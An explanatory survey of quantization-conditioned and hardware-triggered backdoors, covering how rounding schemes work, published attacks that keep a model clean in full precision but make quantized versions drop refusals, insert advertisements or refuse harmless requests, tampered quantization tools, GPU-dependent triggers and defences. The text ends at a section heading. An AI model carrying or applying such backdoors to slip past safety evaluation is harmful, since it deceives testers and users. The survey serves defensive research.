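# Models that misbehave only after quantization or small numerical changes: the evidence, the checks and the defences

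## How quantization works, and why a model can change when it is quantized

Quantization means storing a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with fewer bits by rounding each one to one of a small set of values. A large language model has billions of weights, and when it runs, it mostly multiplies incoming numbers by them and adds up the products. Using fewer bits per weight saves memory and often makes the model faster, but it shifts almost every weight slightly from its trained value. Engineers have long treated these shifts as a question of accuracy, and since about 2021 security researchers have also treated them as a way for a model to pass its tests and then behave differently in use.

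Quantization is so common because it saves memory. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2023) report in *OPTQ* that the 175 billion weights of GPT-3 take up 326 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, more than any single graphics processor (GPU) of the time could hold. *Selecting a quantization method*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of openly released models, says that memory use falls roughly twofold from 16 bits to 8, with accuracy very close to the original, and fourfold from 16 bits to 4, with accuracy still "relatively high". Often a developer tests a model in the format of its release, and somebody else quantizes it later, perhaps without repeating the tests. Pandey and Ye (2025), who have this workflow in mind, write in *Quantization Blindspots* that real deployments almost never run full-precision models, which is too strong if 16-bit formats count as full precision.

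### Number formats

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, a few bits hold an exponent, which sets the number's size, and the rest hold a fraction, which supplies its digits. The 32-bit format, float32, has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Google's bfloat16 keeps the 8 exponent bits but cuts the fraction to 7, so it covers nearly the same range with only two or three decimal digits of precision. One third, for instance, becomes 0.333984375. The older 16-bit format, float16, has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, so it is more precise than bfloat16 but covers a much narrower range.

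In this literature, "full precision" means the higher-precision format, 32-bit or 16-bit, in which a developer releases a model and usually tests it. According to NVIDIA, most developers now train in one of the two 16-bit formats. A few models, including DeepSeek-R1, use an 8-bit floating-point format from the start.

Integer formats have no exponent, so their values are evenly spaced. An 8-bit integer (int8) can take 256 values and a 4-bit integer (int4) only 16. Since weights are mostly small fractions, integers can represent them only when combined with a step size, or scale, which sets the distance between adjacent values.

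### Rounding to a grid

The basic operation is short:

ŵ = s · round(w/s)

Here w is the original weight, s is the step size, and ŵ is the value the quantized model uses. The file stores the whole number round(w/s) for each weight, plus one copy of s for each group of weights. With s = 0.1, a weight of 0.34 gives 3.4, which rounds to 3, so the model uses 0.3. A weight of 0.26 gives 2.6, which also rounds to 3. Every original value between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3, and this range is the rounding interval of 0.3. The interval is one step wide and centred on 0.3, so no weight inside it moves by more than half a step.

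The largest weight in a group usually determines the step. In the formula that Pandey and Ye use, the step s is the largest absolute value divided by 2^(b−1) − 1, where b is the number of bits. A group whose largest weight is 0.7 gets a step of 0.1 at 4 bits, where the divisor is 7, and about 0.0055 at 8 bits, where the divisor is 127. One unusually large weight therefore coarsens the grid for all the other weights in the group. If the largest weight were 7, the 4-bit step would be 1, and weights of 0.34 and 0.26 would both round to 0. This is why most tools divide the weights into small blocks and give each block its own step.

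A toy model has two weights, 0.34 and 0.26. When a harmful request arrives, the model subtracts the second weight from the first and refuses if the result exceeds 0.05. In full precision the result is 0.08, so the model refuses. After quantization with s = 0.1, both weights are 0.3 and the result is 0, so the model complies. Each weight moved by only 0.04, but they moved in opposite directions, so the subtraction added the two errors together.

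Whether the toy model flips depends on the exact step, even between two 4-bit quantizations of the same weights. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) divides the largest weight by 2^(b−1), which for 4 bits is 8 rather than 7. The step is then 0.0875, the two weights become 0.35 and 0.2625, and the model still refuses.

A real network adds up thousands of products where the toy example has two, and this usually makes rounding errors matter less. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the sum of 4,096 of them is typically about 64 times the size of one error, not 4,096 times. Ordinary training does not push the errors towards a particular behaviour, so the 8-bit version of a model trained this way is usually hard to tell from the original. But the errors can also add up in favour of one behaviour, and someone who chooses the weights has some control over the errors.

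### The schemes in use

Six quantization methods recur in the security research. They differ in how they place the grid and in whether they need calibration data, which is a set of sample inputs that the tool runs through the model to decide how to adjust the weights.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that large language models develop a handful of internal dimensions with values up to 20 times larger than the rest, and that these outliers make plain 8-bit rounding inaccurate. On a model with 13 billion weights, plain rounding raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 12.45 to 19.08. Their scheme, also called LLM.int8(), uses 16-bit arithmetic for the outlier dimensions and 8-bit for the other values, which are more than 99.9% of the total. This brought perplexity back to 12.45. The outliers appear in the data flowing through the network,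 so the split depends on the input as well as on the weights.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced NF4, short for 4-bit NormalFloat. Trained weights tend to follow a bell curve around zero, so NF4 places its 16 levels closer together near zero and farther apart in the tails. The aim is for each level to represent about the same number of weights. The rounding intervals are therefore also narrower near zero. Each block of 64 weights shares a scale, and an optional second step quantizes the scales as well. The weights are stored in 4 bits, but the software converts them to bfloat16 before each multiplication. This conversion changes the format of the rounded values and does not recover the original ones.

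Much of NF4's popularity comes from QLoRA, a fine-tuning method introduced in the same paper. QLoRA freezes the 4-bit weights and trains a small set of additional 16-bit weights, called an adapter. For a model with 65 billion weights, this cut the memory needed for fine-tuning from more than 780 gigabytes to under 48. The method is still in everyday use. For example, *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) applies it to a biology task on a single GPU. Anyone evaluating such a model has to test the rounded base model and the adapter together, since neither is used alone.

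FP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format. It did worse than NF4 in the *QLoRA* experiments, but chip makers have since built support for 4-bit floating point into hardware. NVIDIA promotes its own variant, NVFP4, for its Blackwell GPUs.

All of these round each weight more or less independently once the scale is fixed. GPTQ, which Frantar and colleagues published under the title *OPTQ*, instead quantizes a network one layer at a time and one column of weights at a time. After rounding a column, it adjusts the columns not yet rounded to compensate for the error. The adjustments depend on the layer's inputs, which GPTQ estimates from 128 random excerpts of web text. It quantized models with 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits in about four GPU hours.

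In the toy model, GPTQ's effect depends on the calibration inputs. Rounding the first weight from 0.34 to 0.3 lowers the difference between the two weights by 0.04. If the calibration inputs use that difference, GPTQ compensates by lowering the second weight from 0.26 to about 0.22, which rounds to 0.2. The difference is then 0.1, and the model refuses. If they use only the sum of the weights, GPTQ instead raises the second weight to about 0.30, and the model complies. Real layers are far less clear-cut, but Hugging Face lists overfitting to the calibration data as one of GPTQ's drawbacks.

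AWQ, from Lin and colleagues, uses calibration data more sparingly, recording only the average size of the values entering each channel of a layer. Channels that carry large values matter most, so AWQ multiplies their weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. This leaves the product unchanged but shrinks the rounding error on those weights. On OPT-6.7B, an openly released language model, plain 3-bit rounding gave a perplexity of 23.54 and AWQ gave 11.39, compared with 10.86 at 16 bits.

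GGUF is a file format rather than a rounding method. It belongs to llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on personal machines. A GGUF file holds a model's weights and metadata, and according to Hugging Face's *GGUF*, the weights can be in any of many quantized types. Calibration is optional. A llama.cpp tool computes an "importance matrix" from a sample text, and whoever makes the file can choose whether to use it to guide the rounding. Two GGUF files with the same model name and the same bit width can therefore hold different weights.

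| Scheme | Bits per weight | Calibration data | Where people use it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | 8, with outlier dimensions at 16 | No | The bitsandbytes library, which quantizes a model as it loads |
| NF4 | 4 | No | bitsandbytes again, for running models on one GPU and for QLoRA fine-tuning |
| FP4 | 4 | Not for plain rounding; NVIDIA's tools can add it | Recent data-centre GPUs, as NVFP4 |
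| GPTQ | 2 to 8, most often 4 | Yes | Ready-made quantized models on Hugging Face |
| AWQ | 4 | Yes, a small set | Ready-made models, and serving software such as vLLM and TensorRT-LLM |
| GGUF files | 1 to 8 | Optional | llama.cpp and desktop programs built on it, such as LM Studio |

With GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF, someone produces a quantized file that a tester can obtain. With bitsandbytes, the user typically downloads the full-precision release, and their own machine quantizes it in memory as it loads. A tester can check that quantized model only by repeating the loading step with the same library and settings.

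### Many models, one quantized version

Rounding loses information, so a quantized weight of 0.3 doesn't show whether the original was 0.34 or 0.26. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) base a general argument about testing on this fact in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*.

They fix a quantization scheme and group together all the full-precision models that it turns into one and the same quantized model. They call such a group a Quantization Behavioral Equivalence Class, a slightly unlucky name, since their point is that its members need not behave alike. When the scheme rounds every weight separately and the scales stay put, the group has an easy shape: each weight may lie anywhere in its own rounding interval, whatever the others do. With two weights that is a square, and with a billion weights it is a box in a billion dimensions. (GPTQ also maps many models to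 one, but its groups are less tidy, because the rounding of one weight depends on others.)

Very many full-precision models can produce the same quantized model. For example, there are about fifty bfloat16 values and more than three million float32 values between 0.25 and 0.35. If these all round to the same quantized value, two bfloat16 weights in that interval can be set in about 2,500 ways without changing the quantized model. With a billion such weights, the number of possible full-precision models would have more than a billion digits.

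Their proposition states that such a group can contain two models that behave differently on some input. The proof uses one input and a weight that has a rounding interval of nonzero width and affects the scores from which the model picks its answer to that input. Any ordinary network has such weights. If this weight moves along its interval while all the others stay fixed, the scores change smoothly and do not stay constant, so two positions in the interval must give different scores. Both positions round to the same value, so the two models have the same quantized version. If the original decision was closer than the amount by which the scores can shift, moving the weight also changes the model's answer.

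The toy model refuses with weights (0.34, 0.26). With weights (0.26, 0.34), it gives −0.08 and complies. Both pairs quantize to (0.3, 0.3), and the quantized model complies. When two full-precision models behave differently but quantize to the same model, the quantized model must behave differently from at least one of them. Testing one full-precision model therefore doesn't establish the behaviour of the quantized model or of the other full-precision models that quantize to it.

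This argument shows only that outputs can differ, perhaps very slightly, on at least one input. It doesn't show how often an honestly trained model will differ from its quantized version in a way that matters. If the toy model's two weights fell at random within their rounding intervals, only one model in eight would refuse, and the other seven would comply as the quantized model does. The weights that produce disagreement lie in one corner of the square, and ordinary training has no particular reason to end up there, though someone preparing the weights on purpose does. Experiments are needed to find out how far such a person can push the disagreement in a real network. Dardini and colleagues report translation models that never swapped friend and foe at 16 bits but did so for up to 85% of the relevant terms once quantized.

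### Backdoors, and two other ways a tested model can change

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has hidden in a model and that appears only under a condition they chose. In the classic kind, the condition is something in the input, called the trigger. For example, a small patch of pixels in the corner of a photograph can make an image classifier give whatever label the attacker picked. According to Pandey and Ye, such an attacker wants the model to stay accurate on clean inputs, so that normal testing doesn't reveal the backdoor, and to give the attacker's answer on nearly all inputs that carry the trigger. The attack success rate measures the second goal as the share of test cases in which the planted behaviour appears. Pandey and Ye accepted a backdoored model into their experiments only if its rate was at least 95%.

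A quantization-conditioned backdoor is dormant in the full-precision model and becomes active when someone quantizes the model for deployment. Quantization can take the place of an input trigger, so the quantized model may misbehave on ordinary inputs. Some versions need an input trigger as well, and then even the quantized model looks clean until the trigger appears. A single attack success rate means little for these backdoors, so the rate needs to be measured both before and after quantization.

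Here an attacker prepares the weights before release and needs no access to anything afterwards. In the scenario Dardini and colleagues describe, the attacker can publish a model and knows, or guesses from common defaults, which quantization scheme people will apply to it, but cannot alter the quantization tool or reach the user's machine. The attack takes effect when the user quantizes the model by following the normal instructions.

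A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Every chip needs a software library, called the backend, to carry out the model's arithmetic, and the order in which a backend adds floating-point numbers can slightly change the result. These differences are usually unintended and usually harmless, but a small difference from any source can change a decision as close as the toy model's. Evaluations should therefore assess the deployed configuration, meaning the exact weights, number format, quantization tool, adapters, backend and hardware with which the model will run.

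Finally, the weights can change after testing. A memory fault or an attack on the machine can flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Tests run before the flip cannot detect it, although testing a quantized model made from prepared weights might expose a backdoor already in that model.

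## What has been demonstrated with quantized models

The proof by Dardini and colleagues does not show how much an attacker could gain when a model and its quantized version give different outputs. Researchers have tested this by building such models, first small image classifiers in 2021 and then language models from 2024. In one of the strongest results, a chat model with three billion weights failed to refuse about 2% of harmful requests at 16 bits and about 96% at 4 bits.

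What an attacker has to control matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust a model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) reports that earlier attackers needed control of either the original weights or the quantization process, while its own attack needs only a tampered adapter. Most published work concerns attacks that require control of the original weights.

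### Image classifiers in 2021

Four groups published attacks on image classifiers in 2021. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) retrained ordinary networks to behave differently once quantized. Their least targeted attack lowers the quantized model's overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, an attacked ResNet18 classified 93.2% of the test images correctly at 32 bits but only 10.0% at 8 bits, no better than guessing. The same network without the attack scored 93.6% in both formats.

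Any user would notice that, so the group also tried narrower damage. In one experiment, 8-bit quantization took a ResNet18's accuracy on a single class from 98.9% to zero and left the other nine classes at about 92%. In another they planted a backdoor with a small white square as the trigger. The square sent 11.3% of images to the attacker's class at 32 bits and 99.2% at 8 bits, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by only two points. (The 11.3% is probably close to no effect at all, since about one test image in ten belongs to the attacker's class anyway.)

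Gaps of this size don't arise by accident. The same group planted ordinary backdoors in 40 networks without considering quantization, and the success rate differed by an average of 9.6 points between the original and quantized versions.

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, showed that standard industrial tools are enough to activate a backdoor that is dormant in the full-precision model. They used TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones and small devices, and a test release of PyTorch Mobile. TensorFlow Lite was on more than four billion mobile devices by 2020. Across three network types and three image datasets, the trigger had no effect at 32 bits and worked almost every time at 8 bits. None of the four backdoor detectors they tried flagged the 32-bit models. They reported the problem to Google, and the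 TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that no adjustment to the tool would fix it, because the weakness lies in quantizing finished models generally.

In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) assumed an attacker who expects the user to quantize to 8 bits with PyTorch's own tool but doesn't know which calibration images the user will pick. In their harder case, the user calibrates with private images that may look quite different from the training data. They also attacked pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting weights, and report success rates above 90% in most settings. Their scenario includes a model repository that scans every upload for backdoors before listing it. The scan fails because it examines the uncompressed model, so they advise testing a model after compression, in the form in which it will run.

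Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Threats of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains*, also reached nearly 100%. They point out that a user who catches a quantized model misbehaving will naturally check the full-precision original. Because the original behaves perfectly, the user has no easy way to trace the fault to the model's supplier.

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, replicated the backdoor experiment of Hong and colleagues on the same four types of network. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the trigger worked on about 1% of images at 32 bits, on 73% to 99% at 8 bits, and on 94% to 99% at 4 bits. The 73% is an average for one network, VGG16, with a standard deviation of 48 points between runs, which means the backdoor stayed almost wholly dormant in at least one run. The attack therefore isn't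 perfectly reliable, even for attackers who control everything.

On CIFAR-10, VGG16's backdoor stayed inactive at 8 bits, with the same 12.8% success rate as before quantization, but activated at 4 bits, where the rate was 90.3%. Hong and colleagues had found the same pattern five years earlier (29.3% at 32 bits, 30.8% at 8 and 96.2% at 4). A clean result at 8 bits therefore doesn't show that the 4-bit version of the same model is clean.

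Some of the 4-bit figures matter less than they seem to. On Tiny-ImageNet, the MobileNetV2 backdoor worked 99% of the time at 4 bits, but the network's accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 42% to 12%, too low for anyone to deploy it. A comparison network whose backdoor was active in every format lost nearly as much accuracy, so the drop came from the rounding rather than the attack.

### Language models from a dishonest publisher

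Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. The attacker finds a well-behaved model among the many that quantize to the same badly behaved one. The group demonstrated quantized models that wrote code with security holes, inserted content of the attacker's choice into answers, or refused harmless requests.

Unlike the image backdoors, these attacks need no trigger in the input. This makes them more damaging, but also easier to catch if someone examines the quantized model.

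In *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models*, Dong, Li and Guo (2025) targeted safety training. Their models refuse harmful requests in full precision but become easy to exploit after quantization. They report that this weakness, by design, persists when a user fine-tunes the model for another purpose. In 2021, by contrast, Hong and colleagues found that fine-tuning a whole network removed all the effects of their attacks. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own data before quantizing it therefore can't assume that the fine-tuning has removed such an attack.

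Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) proposed a stronger attack in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, which trains the model to widen the gap between good and bad answers. They also re-ran the 2024 and 2025 attacks on the same models, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. Each cell gives the attack success rate at 16 bits, then the range of rates across three quantized formats (8-bit integers, FP4 and NF4).

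| Model | Needless refusal | Harmful request not refused | Advertisement inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.7%, then 0–2% | 3.1%, then 2.7–4.8% | 0%, then 0.1% |
| Attack of 2024 | 1.3%, then 18–25% | 5.0%, then 82–89% | 0.4%, then 23–25% |
| Attack of 2025 | 0%, then 17–25% | 3.1%, then 74–78% | 0%, then 20–25% |
| Attack of 2026 | 0%, then 63–73% | 2.1%, then 94–96% | 0%, then 69–76% |

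At 16 bits all four models look similar, though the one with the strongest attack looks slightly safer than the unmodified model because it complies with fewer harmful requests. A buyer comparing safety scores at 16 bits might well prefer it.

The middle column may overcount harmful answers. Song and colleagues counted any answer to a harmful request as a success if it contained none of a short list of refusal phrases, such as "I am sorry", so a useless or garbled answer would count too. But the unmodified model scores under 5% by the same measure in every format. The attacked models also remain capable after quantization, correctly answering 55% to 59% of the questions on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 60% to 62% for the unmodified model.

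A drop in the TruthfulQA score after quantization might have revealed the 2026 attack. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The unmodified model loses about a point at most when quantized, but the model prepared to stop refusing once quantized fell from 45% at 16 bits to 34% or 35%. The advertising version showed no such clear drop, so testers can't rely on this check alone.

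The low figures for the older attacks are not reassuring. Song and colleagues ran those attacks themselves, and people who propose a new attack have little reason to make the old ones work as well as they can. The figures also depend heavily on the set-up. In the re-run, the 2024 attack inserted the advertisement in about a quarter of answers, but a later attack by many of the same researchers, on other formats, raised the rate of inserted content by 85 percentage points. Computing power isn't much of a barrier either. Song and colleagues' training took about seven minutes on eight data-centre GPUs for a model with one billion weights.

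### Why a complicated scheme is no protection

The three formats in that table are among the simplest. They round each weight more or less independently, so an attacker can work out in advance which changes to the original model will not change the quantized one. Many of the files people download are made with more complex schemes, and until 2025 there was some reason to hope that these were safer.

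In the most popular GGUF types, known as k-quants, the quantization tool tries several step sizes for each small block of weights and keeps the one that gives the smallest overall error. Changing one weight can therefore change the step size and the rounding of every other weight in the block, so an attacker cannot calculate exact rounding intervals. GPTQ is even harder to predict because its adjustments depend on calibration data that the attacker may never see.

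In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed that k-quants are vulnerable. Their attack uses approximate intervals, chosen so that most weights will probably still round as intended. They tested it on three language models and nine k-quant types. Quantization raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points, of inserted content by 85.0 points and of needless refusals by 30.1 points. A single prepared model can target all nine types, so choosing the 5-bit file instead of the 4-bit one, for example, doesn't protect a user.

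The GGUF study also describes a more realistic way for an attack to reach users. Making k-quant files takes some computing power, so most users rely on someone in the community who downloads the original model, converts it to several sizes and uploads the results. If the original was built to misbehave after quantization, these files will be malicious even if the uploader is honest and uses an unmodified copy of llama.cpp, so trusting the uploader isn't enough. When the study appeared in 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 70,000 k-quant models.

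The remaining schemes, GPTQ, AWQ and the GGUF types known as I-quants, use calibration data. *Widening the Gap* (Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attacks consistently failed against these schemes, and presents one that succeeds at high rates against all three. The attack exploits the fact that, in all three, a very large weight makes the grid coarser for its neighbours, which can then round to zero.

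This result undermines the main argument for trusting complicated schemes like GPTQ, which was that an attacker has to know where each weight will round and that these schemes make this too hard to predict. Zhan and colleagues found an effect so coarse that an attacker doesn't need precise predictions. When a whole group of weights is going to collapse to zero, how the scheme would have rounded each one hardly matters. GPTQ and AWQ had been presumed safe because earlier attacks failed, but there was no proof, and a failed attack shows only that one particular method doesn't work.

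Formats may still differ in how easy they are to attack, and a scheme that defeats the older attacks makes an attacker's work a little harder. But choosing AWQ over NF4 is not a security measure, and the choice should rest on speed and accuracy.

### When the quantization tool is compromised

The attacks described so far tamper with the original model. QuRA, the attack in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), instead tampers with the software that quantizes an unmodified model. A weight of 0.34 on a grid with steps of 0.1 would normally be rounded to 0.3, but the software can also round it up to 0.4. Some legitimate methods round certain weights away from the nearest value in this way because it improves accuracy. QuRA creates a backdoor solely by choosing which way to round the weights.

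The attacker never has to see the model. Malicious code in the quantization tool carries out the attack when the user runs it, using the calibration data that the user supplies. Chen and colleagues suggest that the code could come from a dishonest company that offers quantization as a service, a tampered open-source package, or an employee with the right permissions.

The attack is very effective at 4 bits. On three image networks and three datasets, the trigger worked on 78% to 100% of test images, and accuracy on ordinary images was at most 1.87 points below that of normal quantization. For one of the networks, a small vision transformer, the tampered version was more accurate than the normal one on all three datasets, so an accuracy check would have given a user no reason to suspect it. On BERT, an older language model that classifies text, success rates across six tasks ranged from 85%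 to 100%. One of these rates overstates the attack's effect, because the task had only two possible answers and the untampered model already gave the attacker's answer to 49% of inputs containing the trigger.

Quantizing to 8 bits instead of 4 makes this attack harder for some networks but not for others. The steps are about 18 times smaller than at 4 bits, so rounding a weight the wrong way changes much less. For ResNet-18, the attack's success rate was only 35% on CIFAR-10. It reached 95% on Tiny-ImageNet, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 53% to 20%, which any user would notice. For the vision transformer, the success rate was at least 98% on every dataset, with almost no loss of accuracy.

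QuRA doesn't transfer directly to large language models, partly because the tools that quantize them use small, general calibration sets and don't compute the gradients QuRA needs. *LLMQuA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second attack by the same group, which does work on them. It distorts the quantized weights so that the model treats certain words as if they meant something else. In content moderation, accuracy dropped by up to 67.91% on items the model had previously classified correctly. In a second scenario, the model refused more than 90% of the targeted queries. General performance hardly changed on average.

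An untampered original gives no protection against this kind of attacker. A user can get the model directly from its developer, verify the digital signature and run every available safety test, and the model will pass because the fault is introduced only afterwards. If the attacker has instead prepared the weights in advance, the original at least contains something unusual that a good enough inspection might find.

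The attackers in the GGUF study and in Dardini and colleagues' scenario control only the weights and just have to guess which formats people will use. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they argue that earlier attackers had a harder task because they had to control both the training and the quantization.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker must know or guess | What a test of the original shows |
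|---|---|---|
| The published full-precision weights | Which format or formats users will choose | Normal behaviour, although someone has altered the weights |
| A few participants in shared training | The same | Normal behaviour, as above |
| The quantization tool | Little, since the code sees the model when it runs | Normal behaviour, because the original is honest |

The middle row comes from another experiment by Hong and colleagues, on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. The attacker controlled 5 of 100 participants. After about 350 rounds of malicious updates, a backdoor in the 4-bit version of the model worked 81% of the time, up from 20%. In full precision, it stayed below 20%. The experiment used one small image network, so it shows little more than that the attack is possible.

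### Where the evidence is thin

The models tested are small. Song and colleagues used models with one to three billion weights, and the image networks of 2021 were far smaller, while the largest openly released language models have a trillion or more. Size alone probably doesn't protect a model, since a larger one gives the attacker more weights to work with. But preparing a larger model would take far more than seven minutes on eight GPUs, and success rates measured on a 3-billion-weight model may not apply to it.

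Most of the demonstrated behaviours are easy to count. A program can check whether an answer contains a brand name, and another model can judge whether it is a refusal. *ReQOR* (2026), a study of defences, considers inserted content, needless refusals and jailbreaks, much the same list as Song and colleagues. An attacker with a real purpose might prefer a behaviour that is rarer and harder to recognise. Dardini and colleagues' translation models come closer to that, because they confuse friend and foe in a way that looks like an ordinary translation mistake.

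A related gap concerns agents, which are models that operate software on a user's behalf. *AGENTQ*, which appeared only in September 2026, notes that every earlier study had looked at classification or free text. A behaviour planted in an agent could lead to an action, such as a call to the wrong tool, as well as to bad text.

For a tester, the most worrying case is a language model that misbehaves only when it has been quantized and its input contains a trigger. Most published attacks on language models affect ordinary requests, so even a short test of the quantized version would expose a model that inserts an advertisement in 70% of its answers. The image backdoors already require both conditions, so the quantized image models passed ordinary accuracy tests. High success rates in the language experiments therefore measure how strong the planted behaviour is, not how hard it would be to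 find behaviour that was hidden more carefully.

An attacker can't control which quantization scheme the user chooses, so Hong and colleagues tested schemes other than the one the attacker had planned for. A model prepared for quantization with one step size per channel also misbehaved with a single step size for the whole layer, but the reverse didn't hold. Two methods that trim extreme values left the 8-bit backdoor working about 99% of the time. A third, called OMSE, cut the rate to 25%, but it was 88% when one of OMSE's options was switched off.

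So a format the attacker didn't expect sometimes stops an attack, but a user can't tell in advance whether it will. The trend also favours the attacker, since Song and colleagues covered three formats with one model and the GGUF study covered nine. If an attack works in the two or three formats that most people use, it matters little to the attacker that a few people choose others.

### Cases outside the laboratory

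Researchers built every attacked model described here to study the problem. Their experiments establish that the attacks work, but can't show whether anyone has released such a model maliciously.

Chen and colleagues support their scenario with two real incidents, neither of which involved a quantization backdoor. The security company Checkmarx uncovered an attack on the Python software supply chain that affected more than 170,000 users. In 2024 an intern at ByteDance allegedly planted malicious code in the company's AI training system. Both incidents make it plausible that somebody could tamper with a quantization tool, because people have attacked the same sort of software.

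The number of known cases is a poor guide to how common the problem is. A repository that scans only full-precision uploads will miss models that misbehave only after quantization. Users are also poorly placed to report these models, because they can easily blame a strange answer from a 4-bit model on its low precision. Dardini and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the misbehaviour to be mistaken for a natural limitation of the model.

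## Behaviour that depends on the chip, compiler or backend

Two machines can load identical weights in the same number format and still compute slightly different outputs. With 32-bit numbers, the outputs typically differ in the sixth or seventh digit. These differences are far smaller than the error from 4-bit rounding, and engineers have mostly regarded them as a nuisance when reproducing results. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups showed that someone who prepares the weights can make a model's behaviour depend on these differences. Comparing file digests does not reveal this, because the files on both machines are identical.

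### Why identical weights give different results

A floating-point sum depends on the order of the terms, because the computer rounds after every step. Suppose it keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

A GPU adds up thousands of products by splitting them into groups, summing the groups at the same time and combining the subtotals. The backend picks a routine that suits the chip, so the grouping differs between chips. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, used a matrix multiplication to add up the squares of 10,000 numbers, all equal to 0.01, which should give 1. An NVIDIA A100 returned 0.99999994 and the newer H100 returned 0.99999905. The first result is the nearest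 32-bit number below 1, and the second is 16 steps below 1.

Software can also change the order of additions on a single chip. Many deployments use a compiler, which rewrites a model's operations as faster code, often by merging several steps into one. Serving software processes requests from several users together in a batch, and a different batch size can change the order too.

Backends also handle extremely small numbers differently. In bfloat16, ordinary numbers go down to about 10⁻³⁸, and less precise "subnormal" numbers fill the gap between there and zero. Some backends keep subnormal numbers, while others replace them with zero. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), the security company CertiK doubled 4,096 subnormal numbers on a Mac and an A100. The Mac returned zero every time, and the A100 always returned the correct answer.

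These numerical differences normally don't matter. The toy model compared 0.08 with a threshold of 0.05, and an error of a millionth can't change that outcome. An error that small would matter only if the result were within about a millionth of the threshold, which rarely happens by chance.

### Image classifiers that disagree between GPUs

An attacker can deliberately make a model behave differently on different chips. Möller and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company tests a model on one kind of GPU and runs it on another. The attacker supplies the model and knows which GPUs the company uses, but never touches its machines. The attacker wants the model to mislabel a chosen image in production but label it correctly on the test machine, even if somebody investigates that image.

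The group attacked three image models (ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a vision transformer) on five NVIDIA set-ups. Four were different GPUs (the H100, A100, A40 and Quadro RTX 6000), and the fifth was an A100 in a mode that divides one chip into several virtual ones. They ran the attack 100 times for each pair of set-ups, using a new randomly drawn photograph each time, and counted a success when the two set-ups labelled it differently. The success rate was above 94% for every pair that didn't produce bit-for-bit identical outputs. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would not expose them.

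The one exception was ResNet-18 on the two versions of the A100, which gave identical outputs and so left the attacker no difference to exploit. For the other two models, dividing the chip changed the arithmetic enough for the attack to work. Naming the chip as an A100 is therefore not enough to describe a deployed configuration fully.

In a harder version of the attack, the model had to make the mistake on one set-up and be correct on all the others. The attack succeeded in 64% to 99% of runs, depending on the model and the target.

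The attack affects only photographs that the attacker picked in advance, and the model treats other images much as before. The success rate was above 50% for up to four photographs, but the attack became ineffective with more. It therefore suits an attacker who needs one known file misread, but is of little use for making a model misbehave in general.

### Disturbing the attack and removing it

Möller and colleagues also measured how many of their successful attacks survived a change in how the model runs, or in the model itself.

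| Change | Attacks that still work |
|---|---|
| Random noise in the input | Most, up to about 1,000 floating-point steps per value, then a rapid fall |
| Different batch size | Nearly all, about 50%, about 20% or almost none, depending on the model and GPUs |
| Mixed precision (running a 32-bit model partly in 16 bits) | About 25% for the vision transformer, 20% for EfficientNet, 10% for ResNet |
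| One fine-tuning step on clean images | 6.0% for the vision transformer, 0.3% for ResNet, 0% for EfficientNet |
| Three fine-tuning steps | 0.6%, 0.2% and 0%, in the same order |

A change of a thousand floating-point steps is only about a hundredth of a percent of a value, much smaller than one brightness level in an ordinary digital photo. Resizing or recompressing an image would therefore probably stop many of these attacks, and the group accepts noise as a simple defence if accuracy doesn't suffer.

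Fine-tuning works better than a new batch size or number format because it changes the weights and so moves the boundary between the two labels, usually by much more than the GPUs' rounding differences. The attack depends on that boundary lying so close to the chosen photograph that the tiny difference between two GPUs puts the photograph on opposite sides. A different batch size changes the rounding errors but leaves the boundary where the attacker put it, so whether the two GPUs still disagree is partly a matter of luck. Mixed precision makes larger errors, which more often push the photograph to the same side on both GPUs, but not reliably.

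For this reason, Möller and colleagues recommend deliberately modifying a model before deployment rather than relying on incidental changes. This takes little work, since each step used only 256 images. But the user needs clean data and has to repeat any earlier tests because the model has changed.

The rates in the table count only disagreements between two GPUs. If both give the photograph the same wrong label after fine-tuning, the attack counts as removed. That still helps a tester, because the mistake would now also show up on the test machine.

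### Language models and compilers

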